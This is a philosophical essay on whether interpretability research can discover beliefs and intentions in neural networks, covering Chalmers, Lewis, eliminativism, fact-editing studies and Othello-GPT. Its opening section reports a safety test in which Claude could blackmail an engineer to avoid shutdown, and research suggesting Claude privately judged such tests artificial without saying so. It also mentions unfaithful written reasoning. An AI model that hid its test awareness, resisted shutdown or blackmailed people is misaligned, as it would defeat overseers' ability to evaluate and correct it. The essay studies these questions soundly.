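# Discovering a Model's Thoughts and Attributing Intentions to Neural Networks

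## What it would mean to discover a thought in a neural network

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, which produces a network of simple arithmetical units whose detailed workings nobody planned. The field of interpretability tries to explain, in terms a human can follow, what such a network is doing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the explanation in the numbers the network computes on the way from question to answer. They increasingly describe their findings in psychological words, saying for example that a model knew something it did not mention, or planned a line before writing it. Philosophers have argued for decades about what such words mean when people apply them to one another, and much of that argument also applies to networks.

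*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a technique for turning the internal numbers of Claude, Anthropic's language model, into English sentences. Anthropic tests its models in simulated emergencies before releasing them. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also learns something compromising about the engineer that it could use for blackmail. In some runs, Claude blackmailed nobody and wrote nothing to suggest that it doubted the scenario, but the technique's output included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In another test, which checks whether Claude does destructive things such as deleting important files while it writes code, the output showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never voiced any. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark,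 and under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on. Anthropic concludes that Claude might "internally think" that its situation is a test and not say so.

Anthropic writes that the model's internal numbers "encode Claude's thoughts". It also writes that it does not know which thoughts a given set of numbers encodes, and so cannot check a translation directly. This leaves no obvious standard for saying that the numbers encode a thought. If nobody can compare the translation with the thought, something else has to settle whether there was a thought at all, and which one it was.

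### Attitudes and contents

Philosophers would class the alleged suspicion as a propositional attitude, a state such as believing, wanting or intending that one can report with a "that" clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is whoever has the state, A is the attitude and P is a sentence. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else might doubt or fear it. Hoping, doubting and fearing are different attitudes to the same content, which here is that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life.

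The attitude matters as much as the content. Suppose one person believes the front door is locked and another wants it to be, and both find it unlocked. The first has made a mistake and changes their mind, while the second has made no mistake and locks the door. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", because a belief ought to match the world, whereas the world has to change to match a desire.

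In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing more than which concepts are active in it. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so researchers need to know how the concepts combine into a proposition. They also need to know the system's attitude to that proposition. A system that represents a war as having broken out may believe that this has happened or may have it as a goal, and the difference matters for safety. Chalmers calls the search for concepts "conceptual interpretability" and the search for attitudes to whole propositions "propositional interpretability". He writes that researchers already do some propositional work, mostly under other names, but have paid little attention to attitudes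 other than belief and knowledge.

Besides belief and desire, his list of attitudes includes credence, which is belief by degrees (a credence of 0.25 in rain today means taking the chance to be one in four), and supposition, which is taking something as given for the sake of an argument. In Claude's case, "This feels like a constructed scenario" might express a firm judgement, a credence of 0.3, or an idle supposition. If Claude firmly took the emergency for fiction, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in a real one, but if it merely entertained the idea and went on as before, the test may still be informative.

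An attitude such as a belief can be dispositional or occurrent. A dispositional belief is stored and can become active, which is why most people believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. A belief is occurrent when it is active, as when someone is judging that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers locates a neural network's occurrent attitudes in the numbers it computes at the time, and its dispositional attitudes in the numbers that training has fixed. Anthropic's claim is about something occurrent, but it need not be a claim about consciousness. Even in people, occurrent attitudes are not always conscious, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and others are sometimes better placed than we are to recognise them.

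The similar words *intentionality* and *intention* cause confusion in this literature. Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean being about something, as beliefs, desires and fears can be. An *intention* is the state of being set on doing something, and is only one of many attitudes that have intentionality. Someone who shows that a pattern in Claude's network is about blackmail has shown intentionality at most. They would need separate evidence to establish whether Claude ever intended to blackmail anyone.

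### From text to activations

The claim about Claude is a claim about numbers, so it helps to know where the numbers come from. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account. A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first swaps each token for a list of numbers, its embedding, which at this stage is the same whatever the surrounding text. The lists then pass through a long series of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention adds to every token's list some information from the other tokens, in proportion to how relevant they are. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the numbers at "it" take up information from "class". Other units in the layer compute weighted sums of their inputs, put each sum through a simple function and hand on the result.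 After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get the highest score. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again on the longer text.

The *weights* are the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Training adjusts them slightly after each example to make the correct next token more probable. Chatbots are then trained further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. After training, the weights are the same for every text the model receives. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of text, and it exists only while the network is processing that text. Chalmers estimates the length of this list at over 10,000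 numbers per token for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose exact dimensions are a trade secret. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is output, like the answer itself. When Anthropic says that Claude thought something it did not say, it means that the activations contained something that the written text left out.

Millière and Buckner seem right to reject the objection that a system trained to predict tokens does only that, and so has no thoughts to find. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. It treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does, and it overlooks later training, which has other objectives. Rejecting the inference doesn't show that networks have thoughts, so one has to examine the trained network.

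Grammatical number is a good practice case because no one's view of the mind depends on it. "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To investigate whether a model that gets this right keeps track of whether the subject is plural, a researcher can collect sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural and record the model's activations at some layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two groups apart from their activations. If the probe also does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the subject's number.

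They may carry it idly, however, with nothing later in the network depending on it. To find out, the researcher changes the activation on purpose and watches the output, which is an *intervention*. Lasri and colleagues, in a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erased the information about number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making its verbs agree. So the model had been using it. (Philosophical theories of content are largely attempts to say how correlations of the first sort and uses of the second fix what a state is about.)

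A probe can detect only what its maker chose to look for. Researchers can also use an algorithm to find patterns in the activations without choosing in advance what to look for. These patterns are called *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that tend to correspond to one recognisable thing. Chalmers discusses the best-known study of this sort, in which Anthropic trained an auxiliary network to represent each activation of Claude 3 Sonnet with about 100 active units out of 34 million. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

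Another feature was associated with sycophancy, and Chalmers raises a doubt about it that applies widely. People can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. A feature that is active whenever a model flatters its user may therefore reflect how the model behaves without being part of anything it represents. The word "feature" is useful because it leaves this open. Calling the same unit a concept or a thought adds a claim that its activity alone doesn't establish.

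### Everything about Karl

If perfect tools gave us every physical fact about a system, would its thoughts be plain to see? The philosopher David Lewis posed this problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974) with a man called Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system: the mass and charge of each of his particles, his movements, his history, and what would have happened had things gone otherwise. We start with no knowledge of his beliefs, his desires or the meanings of his sentences, and Lewis tells us to "solve for the rest" from the physical facts.

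Lewis was not proposing a research programme, and he says plainly that this is no real-life task of finding out about anyone. He wanted to know how the physical facts *determine* the mental ones, supposing that they do. His answer takes the form of six principles, which he regards as common sense put in order:

- *Charity.* Credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his evidence and training. These include mistakes that we would have made in his place.
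- *Rationalization.* Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. Of the things he could do at a given time, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, which is the value to him of each possible outcome, multiplied by his credence in it and added up.
- *Truthfulness.* Karl and the people he talks to should, by and large, want to utter a sentence only when it is true, and should expect the same of each other.
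- *Generativity.* The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules.
- *Manifestation.* His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy.
- *Triangle.* His beliefs and desires should come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

An assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings is correct if it fits these principles well enough. Lewis allows that there might be no such assignment, in which case Karl has no beliefs, desires or meanings.

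The principle of manifestation allows Claude to have a suspicion that it does not voice in one transcript, because the principle concerns what a subject could be made to say, and people leave most of what they believe unsaid. But if Claude kept denying the suspicion however it was asked, an interpreter who followed Lewis could attribute the suspicion only by also crediting Claude with a reason for hiding it. That reason would be another attitude that needs its own evidence.

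Lewis took the phrase "radical interpretation" from Donald Davidson, whose interpreter has much less to go on. Chalmers describes Davidson's problem as solving for beliefs, desires and meanings given only the facts about behaviour. The interpreter starts by finding out which sentences a speaker holds true. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Davidson thought this was possible before knowing what the sentences mean. Lewis treats Davidson's problem as the part of his own in which the interpreter already has Karl's beliefs in Karl's words and must work out what the words mean and how to express the beliefs in ours. On either description, the interpreter does not examine Karl's brain.

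Some philosophers think that this is enough for language models too. Cappelen and Dever, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, start from the observation that chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering requires beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that a model answered also justifies us in attributing beliefs and intentions to it, without examining the mechanism. The argument applies most naturally to thoughts that a model expresses. It offers little help with an unspoken suspicion unless the suspicion affects what the model does.

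Lewis's facts include everything inside the skull, but his six principles make hardly any use of it. They connect beliefs and desires to bodily movement, dispositions to speak and the history of a person's evidence, and his preferred method begins by extracting the behaviour and the evidence from the physical facts. He also wanted specialised scientific findings kept out of the principles, "on pain of changing the subject". Chalmers is right that Lewis's version leaves room for inner mechanisms as data, but somebody would have to add a principle for inferring beliefs from mechanisms, because Lewis's list doesn't include one.

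In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis later called his original statement "unduly individualistic" because it would be the right question if Karl were a unique being, but Karl has others of his kind. It is far from clear what the corresponding kind would be for Claude (earlier Claudes, all language models, or the people who wrote the training text).

Chalmers restates the problem for machines. The given facts are computational: the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Complete knowledge of the given facts was a philosopher's fiction in Karl's case, but it is close to the ordinary situation for a network, since its developers can copy every number in it and rerun it under altered conditions as often as they like. Anthropic has all of Claude's numbers but writes that it does not know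 what thoughts they encode. It lacks agreed principles for inferring the thoughts from the numbers, and collecting more numbers would not supply those principles.

### A log of thoughts

Chalmers's practical proposal is a "thought log". This would be a second system that takes the computational facts about an AI system as its input and produces a running list of that system's propositional attitudes. His own miniature example comes from a chess program about to move its queen to the square f8, and its four lines come to this:

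| Line | Attitude | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | The system wins this game |
| 2 | Judgement, with credence 0.8 | If the system moves its queen to f8, it will win |
| 3 | Goal | The system moves its queen to f8 |
| 4 | Action | The system moves its queen to f8 |

Lines 2 to 4 all mention the same move, but it is only the "if" part of a judgement in line 2, a goal in line 3, and an action in line 4. A log of active concepts would have shown only *queen*, *f8* and *win*, so a reader couldn't tell whether the program wants to make the move or fears that its opponent will. The order of the lines also matters, because the goal of moving the queen makes sense given the system's existing goal of winning and its judgement that the move will probably achieve it. Chalmers would like an extended log to show such links, so that a reader could see the system's reasons as well as its attitudes.

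A complete log of a system's beliefs is impossible because it would never end. A system that believes some proposition p arguably also believes, dispositionally, that p or q, for every q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example: anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody supposes that a brain stores each of these beliefs separately. A common reply is that a person stores the belief that there are eight and holds the others only implicitly, meaning that they could derive them quickly. But "quickly" is vague, so it is also vague which beliefs belong in the log.

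Chalmers suggests several ways to make the task finite. The log could cover only occurrent attitudes, only the most significant attitudes on some scale, or only those that match a search. Each restriction leaves something out. A log of occurrent attitudes omits any that are inactive during the inspection, which may include the goals one most wants to know about. A log based on search includes only what someone thought to search for. Ordinary probes already have this limitation, since a researcher has to train a new one for each proposition, using examples where it is known whether the proposition is true.

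No existing technique produces the kind of log Chalmers has in mind. Researchers can find features they didn't anticipate, but features mostly correspond to concepts, and it isn't obvious how to get from *Australia* and *hot* to the proposition that Australia is hot, let alone to an attitude towards it. A model's written reasoning is in sentences and sometimes mentions goals, so it looks rather like a log written by the model itself. But it is often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe the process that produced the answer, and it probably omits a lot.

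Another objection is that the log would have nothing to record, because beliefs and desires are mental states and a network has no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by speaking of "generalised" propositional attitudes, which he stipulates do not require a mind. His simplest example is a thermostat, which in some sense represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, though hardly anyone would say that it has a mind. Generalised attitudes also include states whose contents are not much like sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings.

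Probes and interventions might show whether Claude's network contained a state that represented the scene as artificial, and whether that state affected what Claude did. Researchers can investigate this without first settling questions about consciousness or understanding.

But the thermostat also shows a drawback of the generalised notion. If a thermostat has attitudes in this sense, then finding such attitudes in Claude does not yet distinguish Claude from a thermostat. When we learn that a person suspects a trick, we expect them to look for confirmation, to be surprised if the scene turns out to be real, and to be able to tell us about their suspicion. These expectations come with the ordinary notion of belief but not with the generalised one, so researchers have to check each one separately. Chalmers acknowledges this, and leaves the question of whether AI systems have beliefs and desires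 proper to a second project, "mentalistic" interpretability. He expects the disputes there to be partly verbal, because several different notions are called belief. Most readers, however, will take a headline about what Claude "thinks" in the ordinary sense.

### What "discover" assumes

To say that researchers discovered a thought in a neural network is to claim that the thought was there before anyone looked and that the search could have failed. Neptune was discovered in this sense. In the nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet had to be, and astronomers pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. The planet was already there, but the search could have failed. Le Verrier later used the same kind of reasoning to predict a planet inside the orbit of Mercury, and astronomers searched for it and found that it did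 not exist.

Philosophers disagree about what researchers should look for. Representationalists hold that to have a belief is to have an inner state that carries the belief's content and plays the right causal role, for instance by being available for inference and for choosing means to an end. On their view, researchers could in principle point to the thought among the activations or establish that it was missing. Interpretationists, among them Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour those attitudes best explain. On their view, no single activation has to correspond to the thought, and several sets of attitudes may explain the same behaviour equally well.

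It is hard to show that a thought was there before anyone looked when the instrument itself produces language. The system that turns Claude's activations into sentences is a modified copy of the model it describes, and could write a convincing expression of suspicion with very little prompting. Anthropic reports that the system sometimes invents things. One explanation mentioned phrases about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch that kind of error by rereading the text, but the text cannot show whether a suspicion was invented, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Probes have a simpler version of this problem. A classifier with two answers, "singular" and "plural", will give one of them for any activation, even one from a sentence with no subject.

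The best evidence in Anthropic's article that the search could have failed is that it found suspicion in under 1% of ordinary conversations, so the technique evidently doesn't find it everywhere. But the tests are also contrived and read that way. An activation that merely accompanies contrived text could produce the same difference in the figures even if Claude never judged the scene to be a test. It would resemble the sycophancy feature, which may accompany flattery without being a thought about it. Equally contrived scenes that lacked the signs of suspicion would help to separate the two explanations, as would an intervention that removed the supposed suspicion and changed nothing else. For either result to count, the researchers would have to say beforehand how they expect Claude to behave if it believes the engineer and the shutdown are real.

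## Whether a single belief can be picked out in a network that stores many

If beliefs are inner states, someone who could see everything inside a believer should be able to tell one belief from another. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, described a small network for which this seemed impossible. It judged sixteen sentences true or false, but no part of it stored any one sentence. They argued that if human memory works the same way, people have no beliefs.

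Eliminativism about something is the claim that it does not exist, contrary to a theory or common sense. Nearly everyone is now an eliminativist about witches, because we have better explanations for the local disasters people once blamed on them. "Folk psychology" is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, and the paper treats it as a theory that could be false. Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units, and today's language models descend from it.

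### Sixteen sentences about animals

The authors' Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Each sentence enters as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it has:

| Sentence | Animal | What it has | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | true |
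| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | false |

Ten of the sixteen sentences are true and six are false. With every input unit connected to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit to the output, there are 68 weights. Each hidden or output unit also adds a fixed number of its own, its bias, so training has 73 numbers to set. In a standard network of this kind, the computation for an input x₁, …, x₁₆ is

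hⱼ = s(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)

y = s(c + Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j, y is the output, w and v are weights, b and c are biases, and s squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An output near 1 counts as "true" and one near 0 as "false". Training used backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it, and stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in its training set.

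Where among the 73 numbers is the information that dogs have fur? That sentence switches on eight input units, which brings 32 of the 64 input weights into play, along with all four hidden units and everything after them. "Dogs have paws" also uses 32 input weights, and 24 of them are the same ones. Anyone who tried to delete the fur by changing those weights would probably damage the paws too. (The authors' codes guarantee some of this overlap, since all sentences about dogs begin with the same eight digits.)

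A second network, Network B, was trained in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". An older kind of model, which stores each proposition as a labelled node linked to its concepts, would gain one node. Networks A and B differed in many weights all over the network, and no particular difference corresponded to the added sentence. But two networks that start from different random weights usually end up different throughout even if they learn the same sentences, so the added sentence may not explain most of the differences. The sharing of weights within Network A is better evidence that the network doesn't store each belief separately.

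### From shared weights to no beliefs

The argument has five steps:

1. Everyday psychology treats a belief as a separate state that has a meaning and can cause actions and other beliefs. The authors call this "propositional modularity".
2. A network like A has no separate state for each proposition, so it makes no sense to ask whether its representation of one particular proposition helped to produce an answer.
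3. If human memory is a network of this kind, nothing in people fits the description in step 1.
4. When a better theory replaces an old one and contains nothing sufficiently like the things the old one described, those things do not exist.
5. So if human memory is a network of this kind, there are no beliefs.

The conclusion applies to human memory only if human memory is such a network, which the authors do not try to show. They also exclude networks that merely describe how a brain might implement a more conventional memory, as circuits implement a computer program.

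Their best support for step 1 is the story of Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it there. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be in. Either pair of attitudes would explain the trip. Everyday psychology allows that only the wish to see the assistant caused it, although the e-mail might have been enough on its own. Which reason caused the trip is supposed to be a matter of fact. This seems to require that the reasons be distinct states, one of which can cause the trip while the other has no effect. Network A has no such states, because the same weights store everything it has learned.

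Step 4 is harder to assess, because people often replace a theory without concluding that the things it described don't exist. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that Ptolemy's planets were unreal. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly give off, was unreal. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, and that deciding whether the new theory's entities are different enough is "a judgment call". They quote the philosopher William Lycan, who would give up large parts of the common-sense theory of belief before he would say that there are no beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues reply that by Lycan's standard phlogiston exists too, since one could say that it was oxygen all along and that chemists had only been wrong about its properties.

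### Activations, dispositions and tables

Several critics told the authors that they had looked for separate states in the wrong place. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and another sentence gives another set of values. One could treat each set as a point in four-dimensional space and call that point the belief. The authors reply that people keep many beliefs for years without using them, whereas Network A can have only one pattern of activation at a time and loses it when the next sentence arrives.

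This is a good reply for stored beliefs, which Chalmers also places in the weights. But the question about Alice concerns what was active on one occasion, so it is reasonable to look for the answer in the activations. Network A has only four hidden units and only answers "true" or "false", so it cannot have one reason active and another idle. A language model computes thousands of activations at each layer for each token, and some of them might carry one reason while others carry a second.

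A different reply is that beliefs are dispositions. Just as sugar is soluble even when dry, Network A is disposed to answer "true" to "Dogs have fur" even when idle. Ramsey, Stich and Garon accept that such dispositions last but deny that they are separate causes. In Network A, whatever produces one answer is inseparable from whatever produces the others, so one disposition cannot act while the others play no part, as one of Alice's reasons can.

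Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief does not require each belief to be stored separately. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he holds that to believe something is to match closely enough the pattern of dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so if asked, go to the fridge when they want a beer, and feel surprised to find none. How the brain stores the belief is a separate question. A person may also have some of the dispositions and lack others, and then there may be no simple answer to whether they believe it. Network A has one disposition of the right sort, its answer to the sentence, and hardly any of the rest. On this account it is a poor candidate for a believer because it does so little, and giving each sentence its own weights would not make it a better one.

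A dispositional account has more trouble with Alice. The obvious way to find out which reason moved her is to ask what she would have done without it, but in the story she might have gone to the office either way. Other dispositions could help to settle it. If she would have turned back on learning that the assistant was ill, but not on learning that the e-mail server was down, the assistant was probably her reason. Where no such difference exists, a defender of dispositions may have to say that there is no fact about which reason it was. That would be a surprising discovery about Alice, but it would not seem to show that she never believed her assistant was in.

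This gap is the main weakness in the argument. As *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out, quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary ideas about middle-sized objects either, and it does not follow that there are no tables or chairs. Bogdan (2015) goes further and denies that common-sense psychology is committed to any particular design of the mind, treating it as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about one another rather than an early attempt at a science of the mind's inner workings. Stich himself returned to the matter with Ravenscroft in *What is folk psychology?* (1994), arguing that "folk psychology" is ambiguous in an important way, which makes it harder to say which theory would have to be false for beliefs not to exist.

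Bogdan's position seems too strong, because people do ask which of two reasons moved someone and expect an answer. Still, that expectation could be wrong even if people do have beliefs. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon object that the networks have nothing in common that one could describe in terms of weights and units. An interpretationist would reply that both networks do the same thing with the sentence, and that this is the kind of similarity that talk of belief picks out.

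### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In 1990 the authors could not rule out the possibility that a network stores its propositions separately in some way that is hard to see, and this concession matters more now than it did then. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody would find it by glancing at the memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and leave the others alone. The authors agreed that discovering such storage in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find it.

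Kevin Meng and colleagues made a serious attempt in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a language model of 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had released in 2019, and they first tried to find where the model kept a fact. With "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as the prompt, their method runs as follows:

1. Run the model normally, so that it gives "Paris" a high probability, and record every activation.
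2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Paris" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded activations, at one layer and one token. See how much of the probability of "Paris" comes back.
4. Do this for every layer and token, and average the results over many facts.

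Restoring activations just before the answer helped, as expected. Restoring them in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also helped a great deal, and most of that effect came from the feedforward units between attention steps. Meng and colleagues inferred that these units retrieve facts about the subject once the model has processed its name.

To change a fact, they treated one matrix of weights in those layers as a lookup table. The matrix W takes in a list of numbers k (the "key"), which depends on the subject, and gives out another list v (the "value"), which carries what the model goes on to say about it. They averaged the keys that "Eiffel Tower" produces in several contexts to get k\*, and searched for a value v\* that made the model answer "Rome". The new matrix is

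W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the tower's key now leads to Rome. The C term keeps the disturbance to other keys small. The formula can alter every one of about ten million numbers in the matrix, but the alteration has a large effect only on keys that resemble the tower's. A change can therefore be spread over a huge number of weights and still affect mainly one subject, much as in the word-processor example.

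The edited model generally gave the new answer to paraphrases that still named the subject, and mostly kept its old answers about similar subjects. This is much more separation than Ramsey and colleagues expected. The way the edit works also limits it. A prompt about the most famous landmark in Rome doesn't contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so it produces a key for Rome, to which the edit attached nothing new. Similarly, if a prompt mentions only "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars", the model may never compute a key close to k\*, and will then answer from its old associations.

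The failure in reverse may reflect how language models store facts. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They also found that models trained on invented facts in one order did not learn them in the other, although models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt. A language model can take in a new fact from its prompt with no change to its weights, whereas an old complaint about Network A was that you would have to retrain it to add a single fact, which you could simply tell a person. A fact in the prompt also seems more like something the model believes, at least for as long as the conversation lasts.

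Later studies weakened both halves of the 2022 result. Peter Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), found that the tracing method didn't predict which layer was best to edit. They could overwrite a fact in layers where tracing gave little sign of it, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Roi Cohen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), tested whether editing one fact also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that he is the brother of Johnny Depp's daughter. Across about 5,000 edits, the methods they tested often failed to make such related changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part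 2*, examined methods for making a model forget hazardous information and found that most of them appeared to hide it rather than remove it.

Ramsey and colleagues expected networks to separate what they store too little for beliefs to exist. The editing studies found a fair amount of separation, but the pieces that could be separated do not match beliefs. We would ordinarily say that "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome is where the Eiffel Tower is" express the same belief, and that someone who came to hold it would stop recommending Paris to people who want to see the tower. The edit instead changed what the model tended to say after certain names. "Association", the word in Meng and colleagues' title, describes what was edited better than "belief" would.

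### Neurons with one job

Ramsey and colleagues also required that the hidden units, or neurons, of their networks be hard to interpret individually. For years this seemed true of large networks. Researchers found, for example, that the same unit of an image-recognition network could become active for a cat's face or for the front of a car. Many of them concluded that networks use the same units to represent unrelated concepts. They therefore trained auxiliary networks to find features, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet.

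Several studies in 2026 challenged this picture. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a researcher can explain a model's output with as few neurons as features from one common kind of auxiliary network. In October, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a pole.) About 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single job. For instance, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which might be one job or several.

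Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more directly on a related model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. They add that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

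Larger models may be harder to interpret than these figures suggest. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person can't follow an explanation that mentions 286,000 neurons, even if each neuron has a clear function. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports a broader complaint from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Researchers also disagree about what it takes for a neuron to have a single meaning. It might respond only to related inputs, or play only one causal role, and *Getting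 Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a neuron can pass one such test and fail another.

The study most relevant to belief, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This differs from Cammarata's claim, because a neuron can contribute one concept at a time and still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. For example, one neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about John the Evangelist.

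That neuron is easy to interpret, but it is not the belief that John wrote the fourth Gospel. The network uses it in the same way for a fact about software, so switching it off might damage both. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Each fact is therefore still distributed over many neurons, as in Network A, but researchers can now interpret those neurons.

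Identifying a belief also requires knowing how its concepts combine, since "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs" use the same three concepts. Ramsey and colleagues wrote that if one unit stands for one property and another unit for a second, a strong positive connection between them might count as the network's representation that whatever has the first property also has the second. With readable neurons, researchers can look for such connections in a large model, which makes the question about Alice testable. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts by several routes. By switching off one route at a time, a researcher could find out which one produced "Paris" on a given occasion, the sort of question that made no sense for Network A.

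Even a complete map of those routes would not show whether the model believes what it represents. A model that continues a novel in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome has to connect the tower with Rome throughout the story, so the connection alone does not show whether the model takes the story to be true.

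## The Othello network and what makes an inner state a representation

A network can believe something only if it represents it. Philosophers have several theories of what makes a physical state represent one thing rather than another. Since 2022, much of the argument about how these theories apply to neural networks has concerned a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Othello is a useful test case because there are few facts the network might represent, and anyone can work them out exactly.

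### A board that was never in the data

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two black and two white discs in the middle. A player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own, and flips the discs in between to the player's colour. A move that would flip nothing is illegal. Since discs keep changing colour, whether a move is legal depends on the whole board and not on any simple feature of the last move, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out.

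Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model called Othello-GPT on records of Othello games. Each record lists squares, such as F5, D6, C3, in the order the players filled them. The model has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and its only task was to predict the next token. Its input did not include the rules, the colours of the discs, or any indication that C4 is next to C5. The main version learned from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random, so it had no good play to imitate.

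After training, the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization alone can't explain this, because Black has four possible opening moves, and a model trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of them still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

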